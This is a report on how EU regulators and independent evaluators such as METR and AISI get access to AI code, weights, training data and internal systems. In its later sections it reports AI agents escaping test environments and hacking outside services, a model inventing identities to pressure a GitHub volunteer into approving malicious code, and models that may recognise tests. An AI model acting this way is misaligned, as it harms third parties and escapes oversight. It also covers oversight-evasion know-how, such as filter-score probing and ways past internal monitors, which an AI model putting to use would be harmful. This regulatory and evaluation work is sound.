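Article 74(13) doesn't mention weights, although a person's score depends on them as well as on the code. An authority investigating a complaint that the tool gives women slightly lower scores would probably learn more from the weights than from the code.

The authority may be able to get the weights under its general powers. The 2019 regulation covers technical data about a product and "embedded software" if the authority needs access to assess compliance, and the authority doesn't have to try other methods first. Weights are arguably technical data, and on a device they may also be part of the embedded software. A provider would reply that the legislators can't have meant to set a strict test for access to source code and a weaker one for access to weights, and Article 74 doesn't resolve the question.

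It is also unclear when an authority can demand the source code of a system that is not high-risk. Article 74(13) refers only to high-risk systems, so an authority investigating an app that makes sexual images might rely on the general powers and face a less strict test than it would for a hiring tool. Article 74(13) could also be read as the only route to source code under the Act. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou treat the AI Act as the more specific law, which takes precedence over the 2019 regulation where the Act has its own rule. That supports the strict test for high-risk systems but doesn't settle the question for other systems.

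### Systems under the AI Office

The AI Office took over sole responsibility for some AI systems on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. As with pre-sale assessments, these are systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

When the developer of a language model sells its own hiring assistant, the AI Office supervises that assistant, but a national authority supervises a hiring tool that an unrelated start-up builds on the same model. Employers who use either tool answer to their national authority, unless they belong to the model developer's corporate group. For the developer's own assistant, the AI Office would therefore ask for the training data, and the national authority would ask employers what they do with the scores.

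National authorities still supervise several kinds of AI system even if a company builds them on its own model. These include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as some systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

A national authority that suspects a breach in a system under the AI Office can ask the Office to take up the case. The Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. In the start-up's case, the national authority may need information about the underlying model that it can't obtain. Article 75(3), which SpringLex (2024) reproduces, lets the authority ask the AI Office for it, and the Office must supply any information the Office considers relevant within 30 days.

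The AI Office has the same powers as a national authority, including access to data sets and source code. Under the Omnibus, it can send a simple request for information, which the company may decline, or adopt a binding decision, which the company can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. In both cases, the company risks a fine if it gives incorrect or misleading information.

During an inspection, AI Office staff may copy records, seal rooms and ask employees for explanations. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not demand information from the AI Office's file or review whether the inspection is necessary.

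The AI Office's power to enter premises applies only in the EU, so it can't enter a developer's offices or data centres in California. It can still inspect remotely, and it can order the developer to give it access to the system and explain how it works. It may also appoint independent experts and auditors. This could let evaluators such as METR get evidence without depending on a developer's goodwill, although the Omnibus doesn't specify what access such experts would get.

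A company that ignores a binding decision may have to pay up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, on the most natural reading of an awkwardly worded provision. A company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, could therefore owe up to €500,000 for each day it withholds source code. One-off fines are also possible.

Companies can instead offer commitments, such as deleting the career-gap rule. The AI Office can make these binding and close the case, but it can reopen it if the company gave incomplete or misleading information. It must publish the company's name and the main content of the decision, so rejected applicants could learn the outcome even though they never see the evidence.

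### How equality bodies get documents

An equality body may want the same evidence to decide whether an employer has broken anti-discrimination law. Article 77 of the AI Act gives access rights to public bodies that enforce fundamental rights. The Austrian government's Digital Austria page *Artificial Intelligence* lists their fields, including equal treatment, data protection and the protection of children and employees.

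The original version, which the European Commission's *Article 77* page still displays, let an equality body request any documentation that the Act requires for the high-risk uses in Annex III, as long as it informed the market surveillance authority. Since the Omnibus, the equality body has to send its request to that authority, which must provide the documentation and, where necessary, get it from the provider or deployer.

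This adds a step, and the Omnibus sets no fixed deadline for the authority. It requires only that the authority act "without undue delay". In other respects, the right has become broader. The new version covers information as well as documentation and no longer mentions Annex III, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* page, which prints both versions. The authority must also supply the material in machine-readable form, which would make it easier for an equality body to recalculate the provider's results for men and women.

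The European Union's legislators explain in a recital that these bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws. An equality body that may already question employers or software companies can still do so, but a body without such powers can no longer go directly to the provider.

If the equality body can't tell from the documents whether there was a violation, it can ask the surveillance authority to organise technical tests of a high-risk system, and it can be closely involved in the testing. This rule hasn't changed. For the hiring tool, the two bodies could design the pairs of CVs together, which would help an equality body that understands discrimination law but has no engineers.

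The procedure is less clear when the AI Office supervises the system. The Office has the same role as a surveillance authority, so it would presumably handle the request. But Article 75a allows information collected under it to be used only for the purposes of the AI Act, and an equality body wants to use it under anti-discrimination law. Sharing is arguably a purpose of the Act, because Article 77 provides for it, but a company might still contest the use of its files in a discrimination case.

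### Trade secrets

Developers worry that authorities won't keep their secrets. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou report that Microsoft and Google were among the companies that raised concerns about trade secrets while the Act was being negotiated. A provider that hands over code or data has to trust the authority to keep it secure, and if code leaks, a fine or compensation won't make it secret again.

*Trade secrets in the AI era*, a law firm analysis by Maienza, argues that an AI system's competitive edge often lies in how the developer trains it rather than in its source code. If she is right, the Act may give weaker protection to the more valuable asset, because an authority must pass a strict test to see the source code but can get the training data whenever they are relevant and necessary.

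Article 78 provides most of the protection for material that providers hand over. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* page, authorities and notified bodies must protect trade secrets, including source code, take effective cybersecurity measures, and delete data as soon as they no longer need them. These duties govern how an authority handles evidence it has received and don't entitle a provider to withhold it. Article 74(12) also allows remote access to data sets, which offers further protection.

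Some critics think the Act protects secrets too much. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou cite Madalina Busuioc and colleagues, who feared that confidentiality would keep information about AI systems from the public. Authorities may obtain the only information that the provider hasn't selected or edited, so keeping it confidential denies civil society a rare chance to check the provider's account. However, the 2019 regulation requires authorities to publish what they consider relevant to protecting users, while respecting commercial secrecy. An authority could presumably announce that the hiring tool rejects people with career gaps without publishing the code.

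The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a related conflict in February 2025. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing automatically. When she asked how the company had reached its result, it claimed that a trade secret protected it from telling her more. According to the full judgment on the legal database BAILII, the information it did give her suggested that her credit was very good.

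The court decided that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used her data, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If a company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the responsible authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

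The judgment concerns an individual's rights under data protection law and doesn't interpret Article 74, but it suggests that a provider can't keep evidence from a market surveillance authority merely by calling it a trade secret. It would be odd if a company had to show its secrets to an authority because one customer wanted an explanation, but could withhold them from an authority with an express right to inspect them.

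Providers can still dispute how an authority gets access. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 decision by Germany's Federal Supreme Court that any disclosure of trade secrets in competition investigations must be suitable, necessary and appropriate. On similar reasoning, the hiring tool's provider might offer to let officials read the code at its office but refuse to give them a copy. Article 74(13) mentions only "access" to source code, whereas the 2019 regulation expressly allows authorities to copy material they obtain under it.

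### Source code in trade agreements

Governments have also restricted demands for source code through trade agreements. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), a government may not make access to source code a condition for importing, selling, distributing or using software. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation or proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. This summary comes from *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review Oct 2025* (2025) by Public Citizen, an American consumer group that criticises the clause.

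The USMCA doesn't bind the EU, but a North American law modelled on Article 74(13) would probably fit the exception, because the authority asks about one system and has to give reasons. A law requiring every provider to deposit its code before sale would not fit. The pre-sale access in Annex VII is a harder case because it can be a condition of getting a certificate, but it covers a model's parameters and not its source code. Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)* defines an "algorithm" as a sequence of steps for solving a problem or obtaining a result, and a list of weights doesn't obviously meet that definition. The CPTPP, a trade pact among mainly Pacific countries, and the EU's trade agreement with the United Kingdom also have source-code clauses.

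Public Citizen objects that the USMCA exception allows a regulator to act only after harm has occurred, and that the regulator may need the code to find grounds for an investigation. This is a serious problem for faults that rarely affect a system's outputs, such as a hidden security hole. It is less serious for the career-gap rule, since complaints and test CVs would justify an investigation before anyone reads the code. The group also warns that the clause limits independent audits. An outside auditor who isn't part of an official investigation may need the provider's consent.

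The United States, Mexico and Canada are reviewing the USMCA. On 18 October 2026, the *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* (2026) from ICPA, an association of trade-compliance professionals, listed the digital trade chapter as under active negotiation and its legal rules as unchanged.

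## The European Commission's access to general-purpose models

If the hypothetical hiring tool runs on another company's language model, a national authority investigating the tool must ask the AI Office for information about that model. Only the European Commission, through the AI Office, can enforce the AI Act's rules for such general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from a model's provider, test the model, request changes and impose fines.

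With some exceptions for open-source models, providers must document their models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content, according to *Generally Speaking* (2025), a guide by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The most capable models count as having "systemic risk" because their failures could cause large-scale damage across the EU. Their providers must also assess and reduce such risks, report serious incidents and take cybersecurity measures, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

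### Documents, tests, measures and fines

| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request the provider's documentation and additional information | It needs the information to assess compliance |
| 92 | Test the model, itself or through independent experts, and demand access to do so | The documents are insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| 93 | Request steps to comply or to reduce a risk, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | The measure is necessary and appropriate; for steps to reduce a risk, an evaluation has raised serious concern |
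| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider broke the rules, ignored a request, gave misleading information or refused access, intentionally or through negligence |

Suppose a developer states in its documentation that its model refuses 99 percent of requests for help with breaking into computer networks. Under Article 91, the AI Office can ask for the test prompts and the results. If the developer tested only in English, these documents can't show how the model responds in Polish. The Office can then run its own tests under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board, a group of representatives from EU countries. If the model refuses only 60 percent of the Polish requests, the Commission might use Article 93 to ask the developer to fix this.

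The Commission can begin an investigation of systemic risk by examining the model itself, because Article 92 requires documents to be insufficient only when the Commission is checking a provider's compliance. A notified body, by contrast, can ask for a model's parameters only as a last resort. One likely trigger for a systemic-risk investigation is an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. The panel can issue one by simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

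Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that, unlike the EU's laws on large online platforms, the Act doesn't directly empower the Commission to interview staff or inspect premises, except where it acts as a market surveillance authority for AI systems. In the example, the AI Office can send the developer written questions, but it can't visit the engineers to ask why they never tested in Polish.

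### What access to a model can include

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* of 20 July 2026 requires the Commission to adopt a decision to get access to a model. The decision must set the technical means, components, conditions and time limit. The regulation sets no minimum time limit. A provider that needs longer must ask before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission will consider whether a delay would harm the investigation.

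Article 2 of the regulation lists API access, internal access, and access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It also lists access to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model is running. In the example, an API would be enough to measure how often the model refuses. To learn what the model could do for an attacker who got past the refusals, the AI Office would want a version without safety training, which a developer may keep for its own tests. The regulation doesn't define "internal access", but the term presumably covers such versions.

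With the weights, the Office could retrain the model on a few hundred examples of answers that help attackers and see whether it stops refusing such requests. Access to the hosting infrastructure would let the Office check who can copy the weights and whether a supposedly closed test environment can connect to the internet.

The regulation doesn't define "system state" either. The term would naturally include the model's activations and any hidden instructions the provider adds to a user's message. If the model refuses more often when it recognises a test, an evaluator who finds the activations linked to this recognition could suppress them and rerun the same prompts. If the refusal rate then falls from 99 to 80 percent, the provider's figure probably overstates how often the model refuses in ordinary use. The evaluator would also have to suppress unrelated activations for comparison, because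 almost any interference can change a model's answers.

The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and the wording allows for more. This removes a common disadvantage of outside testers, who often work with a more restricted version of the model than the developer's staff use. The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so a study of refusals in Polish would probably not justify a search of the provider's servers.

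A provider might contest the demand for weights. Article 92 of the Act mentions APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. The Commission's implementing regulation sets out the details of that article and can't give the Commission new powers. The Commission would answer that "further appropriate technical means" is an open category and that weights fit it at least as well as source code does. The Commission's argument seems stronger, since an evaluator often learns more about a model from its weights than from its code.

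The list also omits training data, although notified bodies and market surveillance authorities have an express right to access them for high-risk systems. The Commission could request the data as additional information under Article 91, or argue that employee-level access includes them. The provider could reply that the legislators granted this access for high-risk systems and chose not to do so for general-purpose models.

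The Commission's decision can set minimum requirements for performance, latency and throughput. These matter because a limit on queries can ruin an evaluation. A test with 30,000 prompts takes twelve and a half days at 100 prompts an hour, but three hours at 10,000 an hour. The provider must also remove any constraint that materially impedes the evaluation, which would include an automatic filter that blocks an account after repeated questions about network attacks.

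**Logs of the Commission's tests.** The Commission can require the provider to switch off logs of its access to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the prompts might train the model to answer them well, or work out which weakness the Commission suspects. But the logs could also help the provider notice an intruder using the Commission's account to copy the weights, which the Act obliges it to guard against. As a compromise, the provider could log how much data leaves the servers but not the prompts and answers.

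Even with logs switched off, a provider could send the Commission's queries to a better-behaved model than the one its customers use. With access to the hosting infrastructure, the AI Office could check for this by computing a hash (a short code that changes if anything in a file changes) for the weights it tests and for the weights on the servers that handle customers' queries. If the hashes match, the weights are the same, though the filters and instructions around them may still differ.

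### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do an evaluation on its behalf. Under its regulation, it can choose them through an open call, keep a standing list of experts, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel.

To judge an expert's independence, the Commission has to consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This creates a difficulty because evaluators often gain their experience by working with developers. METR, for example, recently studied internal models at four developers. The regulation doesn't automatically bar experts with such contracts, so the Commission will have to decide case by case how much independence to give up for skill.

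Experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain adequate security. These duties address a developer's most obvious worry, that its weights or code will leak through someone else's computers. The developer can object to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, a standard few objections will reach.

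### How a provider can defend itself

The Commission can request information and test models before it opens formal proceedings for a fine. Even at this stage, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if it has made at least a prima facie finding of an infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act don't mention interim measures, so a provider ordered to hold back a model would probably ask the EU's Court of Justice whether an implementing regulation can introduce them.

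Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for an answer. The answer may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes of evidence. *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days. The final version kept the draft's provisions for access to weights and hosting infrastructure.

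After the provider receives the Commission's findings, it can see the documents cited in them, with other parties' business secrets redacted. Normally, only named outside lawyers, economic advisers and technical experts may read the Commission's other evidence unredacted, and they may not share it with the provider. The file might contain a complaint from a company that builds on the model, or a competitor's description of its own security. The restriction protects these sources, but it also prevents the provider's engineers, who know the model best, from examining all the evidence. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from the outside advisers.

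The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts the period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court. A provider therefore can't expect a long evaluation to make a case lapse.

### The first requests

On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, under the title "Simple request for information". Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, discusses the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He considers them less simple than their title suggests. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and reads the requests as a sign that the Office now expects providers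 to have their documents ready.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent these questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but not to others because it had already been in close contact with them.

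More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, according to Euractiv. The questions went to developers that hadn't published the required summary of their training data or hadn't answered informal enquiries. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reported that the Commission confirmed the total on 1 September without naming any company. The recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

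According to Euractiv, if a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company only if it fails to answer that one too. The Omnibus sets out a similar two-step procedure for AI systems.

In October the Commission began asking about specific incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems got out of control and attacked outside computers. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had left its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026),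 both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

The Commission has since confirmed both names. In *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, it describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about "loss-of-control incidents". It asked the companies to list all instances in which their models had breached containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result. Members of the Scientific Panel have contributed questions since a special meeting on 9 October, so these requests appear to be from a later round than the one in August.

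Without the request for all instances, the AI Office would depend on what companies choose to report. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI hadn't filed a report the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, an outside software service. A company can be fined separately for an incomplete answer to a formal request, which gives it a reason to search its records properly.

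It is unclear whether the Commission has ordered a test of any model since August. Its account of the panel's November meeting mentions enforcement actions and discussions about evaluations, but not a decision under Article 92. The omission is weak evidence, because the implementing regulation doesn't require the Commission to announce such a decision. Soares reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has called information requests "a necessary first step" but said they aren't enough to enforce the Act.

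### Models still in testing

The incidents happened during the companies' own tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to such tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a provider places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation and that its central concepts rest on the assumption that a company has released something.

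The Commission relies on duties that begin before release. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But the article applies only to general-purpose models, and the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it has these early duties only for models it eventually sells.

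A Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews anonymously, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why a developer should be responsible for the damage, but it doesn't identify the provision that brings the model under the Act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of business. A company doesn't supply a model by losing control of it. Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a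 laboratory or simulation, to gather reliable data. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition.

In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) argues that the EU AI Act may cover unreleased models that companies use internally. She notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal-only research model had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, examines four ways to bring such models under the Act through Article 2(1), which defines its scope. He also tests them against possible objections, including Article 2(6), which exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development.

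Much may depend on how a company uses the model internally. Recital 97 of the Act suggests that the duties for models don't apply to a model used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for a commercial chatbot could well fall outside this exception. A model that engineers are only testing in a closed environment is more likely to qualify, at least until it leaves that environment.

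Even if Scannell is right about testing, the Commission may be entitled to answers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer other models in the EU and must manage the risks of those models. A containment failure in one test is evidence about safety practices the company also applies to its released models, and Article 91 requires only that the information be necessary to assess compliance. A demand for access to the unreleased model itself would be harder to defend, because Article 92 covers general-purpose models as the Act defines them.

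The same uncertainty affects the duty to report incidents. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, which it did, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. If it doesn't, the AI Office might not know there was an incident to ask about. Mätzler notes that the Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build on others' models. These could alert it to some of the incidents that companies don't have to report.

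### Staff and technical capacity

Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect. Virkkunen gave somewhat higher numbers in a parliamentary reply in June. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The two sources may have counted differently. On either count, the Office has little more than one safety specialist for each company that received a request in August.

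A team of that size can read 30 sets of answers, but testing a model in depth takes much more work. To test the model that refuses attack requests, the staff would have to write prompts in several languages, check thousands of responses, retrain the model and study its activations. They might then have to start again when the developer releases a successor.

The Commission can draw on outside help for some of this. It appointed 60 independent experts to the Scientific Panel in June, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most of them work in academia, according to the Commission's page on the panel. The AI Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but still does not have enough political backing,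 resources or technical expertise.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, considers the power to restrict a model's availability on the market one of the strongest tools in the Act. But he told Soares that a provider could claim to have fixed the problem, or shut the model down and switch to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Commission's Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. He also wants regulators to specify which safeguards they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with the safety problem.

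## Access by agreement at frontier AI developers

Most outside assessments of the leading AI models happen at the developer's invitation, not under a legal order like the European Commission's. A contract sets what the assessor may see, for how long, and how much the public will learn. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders rarely see the terms of these contracts, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

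### Who gets in

Two government institutes test models by agreement: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's technology department. In 2024 they tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. OpenAI and Anthropic later let both institutes study their safeguards, as Charnock and colleagues describe. The institutes got several versions of the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, details of the filters' design and known weaknesses, and the filters' scores for individual messages.

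With those scores, a tester can see how close a blocked request came to passing instead of having to guess. Suppose a filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5. If a request for help with a cyberattack scores 0.52, a small rewording may get it through.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a few days. It found little deception but warned that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. Such short access leaves little time to build new tests that a model won't recognise.

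AISI also tests models as agents that act on the live internet. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real person, a volunteer on the software platform GitHub, into approving malicious code, according to a summary published with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). AISI said it had investigated and found no evidence of real-world harm.

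METR has worked with developers since March 2023, when it tested GPT-4 and Claude. In 2026 it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release, according to METR's *Updates*. It takes no payment for such work but accepts access to the models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The same page lists evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR did without their developers' involvement.

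In February and March 2026, METR studied the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR could read the raw text of the models' reasoning and got information about how each company used and monitored AI. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly resistant to security measures.

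METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* sets out the terms on which companies took part. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, although earlier agreements had given companies that right over certain evaluations. They could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also withdraw without the public knowing, as long as it hadn't yet approved its information for publication.

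METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

Later agreements gave outsiders more access to the companies' internal systems. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the working system, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this.

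In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to a Japanese news report, the six team members can use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, and have company hardware and a place to work (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consultancy Accenture.

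### How METR measured research speed at Anthropic

METR was already at Anthropic by then, for an eleven-week study of how much AI speeds up AI development. If models do more of the research, the next generation arrives sooner, and outsiders have less time to examine the current one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the results.

The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. It saw measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists staffing data and employee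 surveys.

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it expected. METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models, so it ran no tests of its own on them. Its evidence was therefore almost entirely outside-the-box, meaning it came from records and people.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where the goal is clear and someone can grade the result. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

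The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

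Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Internal evidence can also be weak. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these estimates as very loose evidence. An engineer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the computers to run it, and the experiment may fail.

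METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, AI contributes 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI the company would progress at 1.2 times its old rate. METR thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher it interviewed thought hiring was the biggest. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration.

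Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80 percent figure. He borrows a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. Labour includes work done by AI, and R&D compute is the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI doubles the effective labour and R&D compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed of progress, the company also has to double its R&D compute.

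Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand this computing power as its researchers became more productive. When he includes that expansion, AI's share falls below half. If he is right, limits on research computing would be more effective than METR's figure suggests. However, his argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, while METR saw the company's computing data.

### What Anthropic redacted

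Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

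Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, Brinsa reports. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

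Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A graph showing which training method produced the largest gains would help any competitor, and anyone worried about the speed of AI development should hesitate to publish it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and a reader can't tell how many of them the safety argument alone would justify.

A reader can still see from the published benchmark analysis how much the estimate changes with each assumption, but the analysis depends on the scores of unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate.

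Readers have to trust METR on the 80 percent figure. They also have to trust its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, because Anthropic redacted the details. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR also states that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain about it, so experts might well have disagreed even if the report had been published unredacted.

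METR gives some grounds for trust. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

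The private evidence was more specific than what Anthropic published. Brinsa recounts that the company's public report in August described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report.

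Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it left readers thinking the company was further from 2 than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, and found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### What counts as appropriate access

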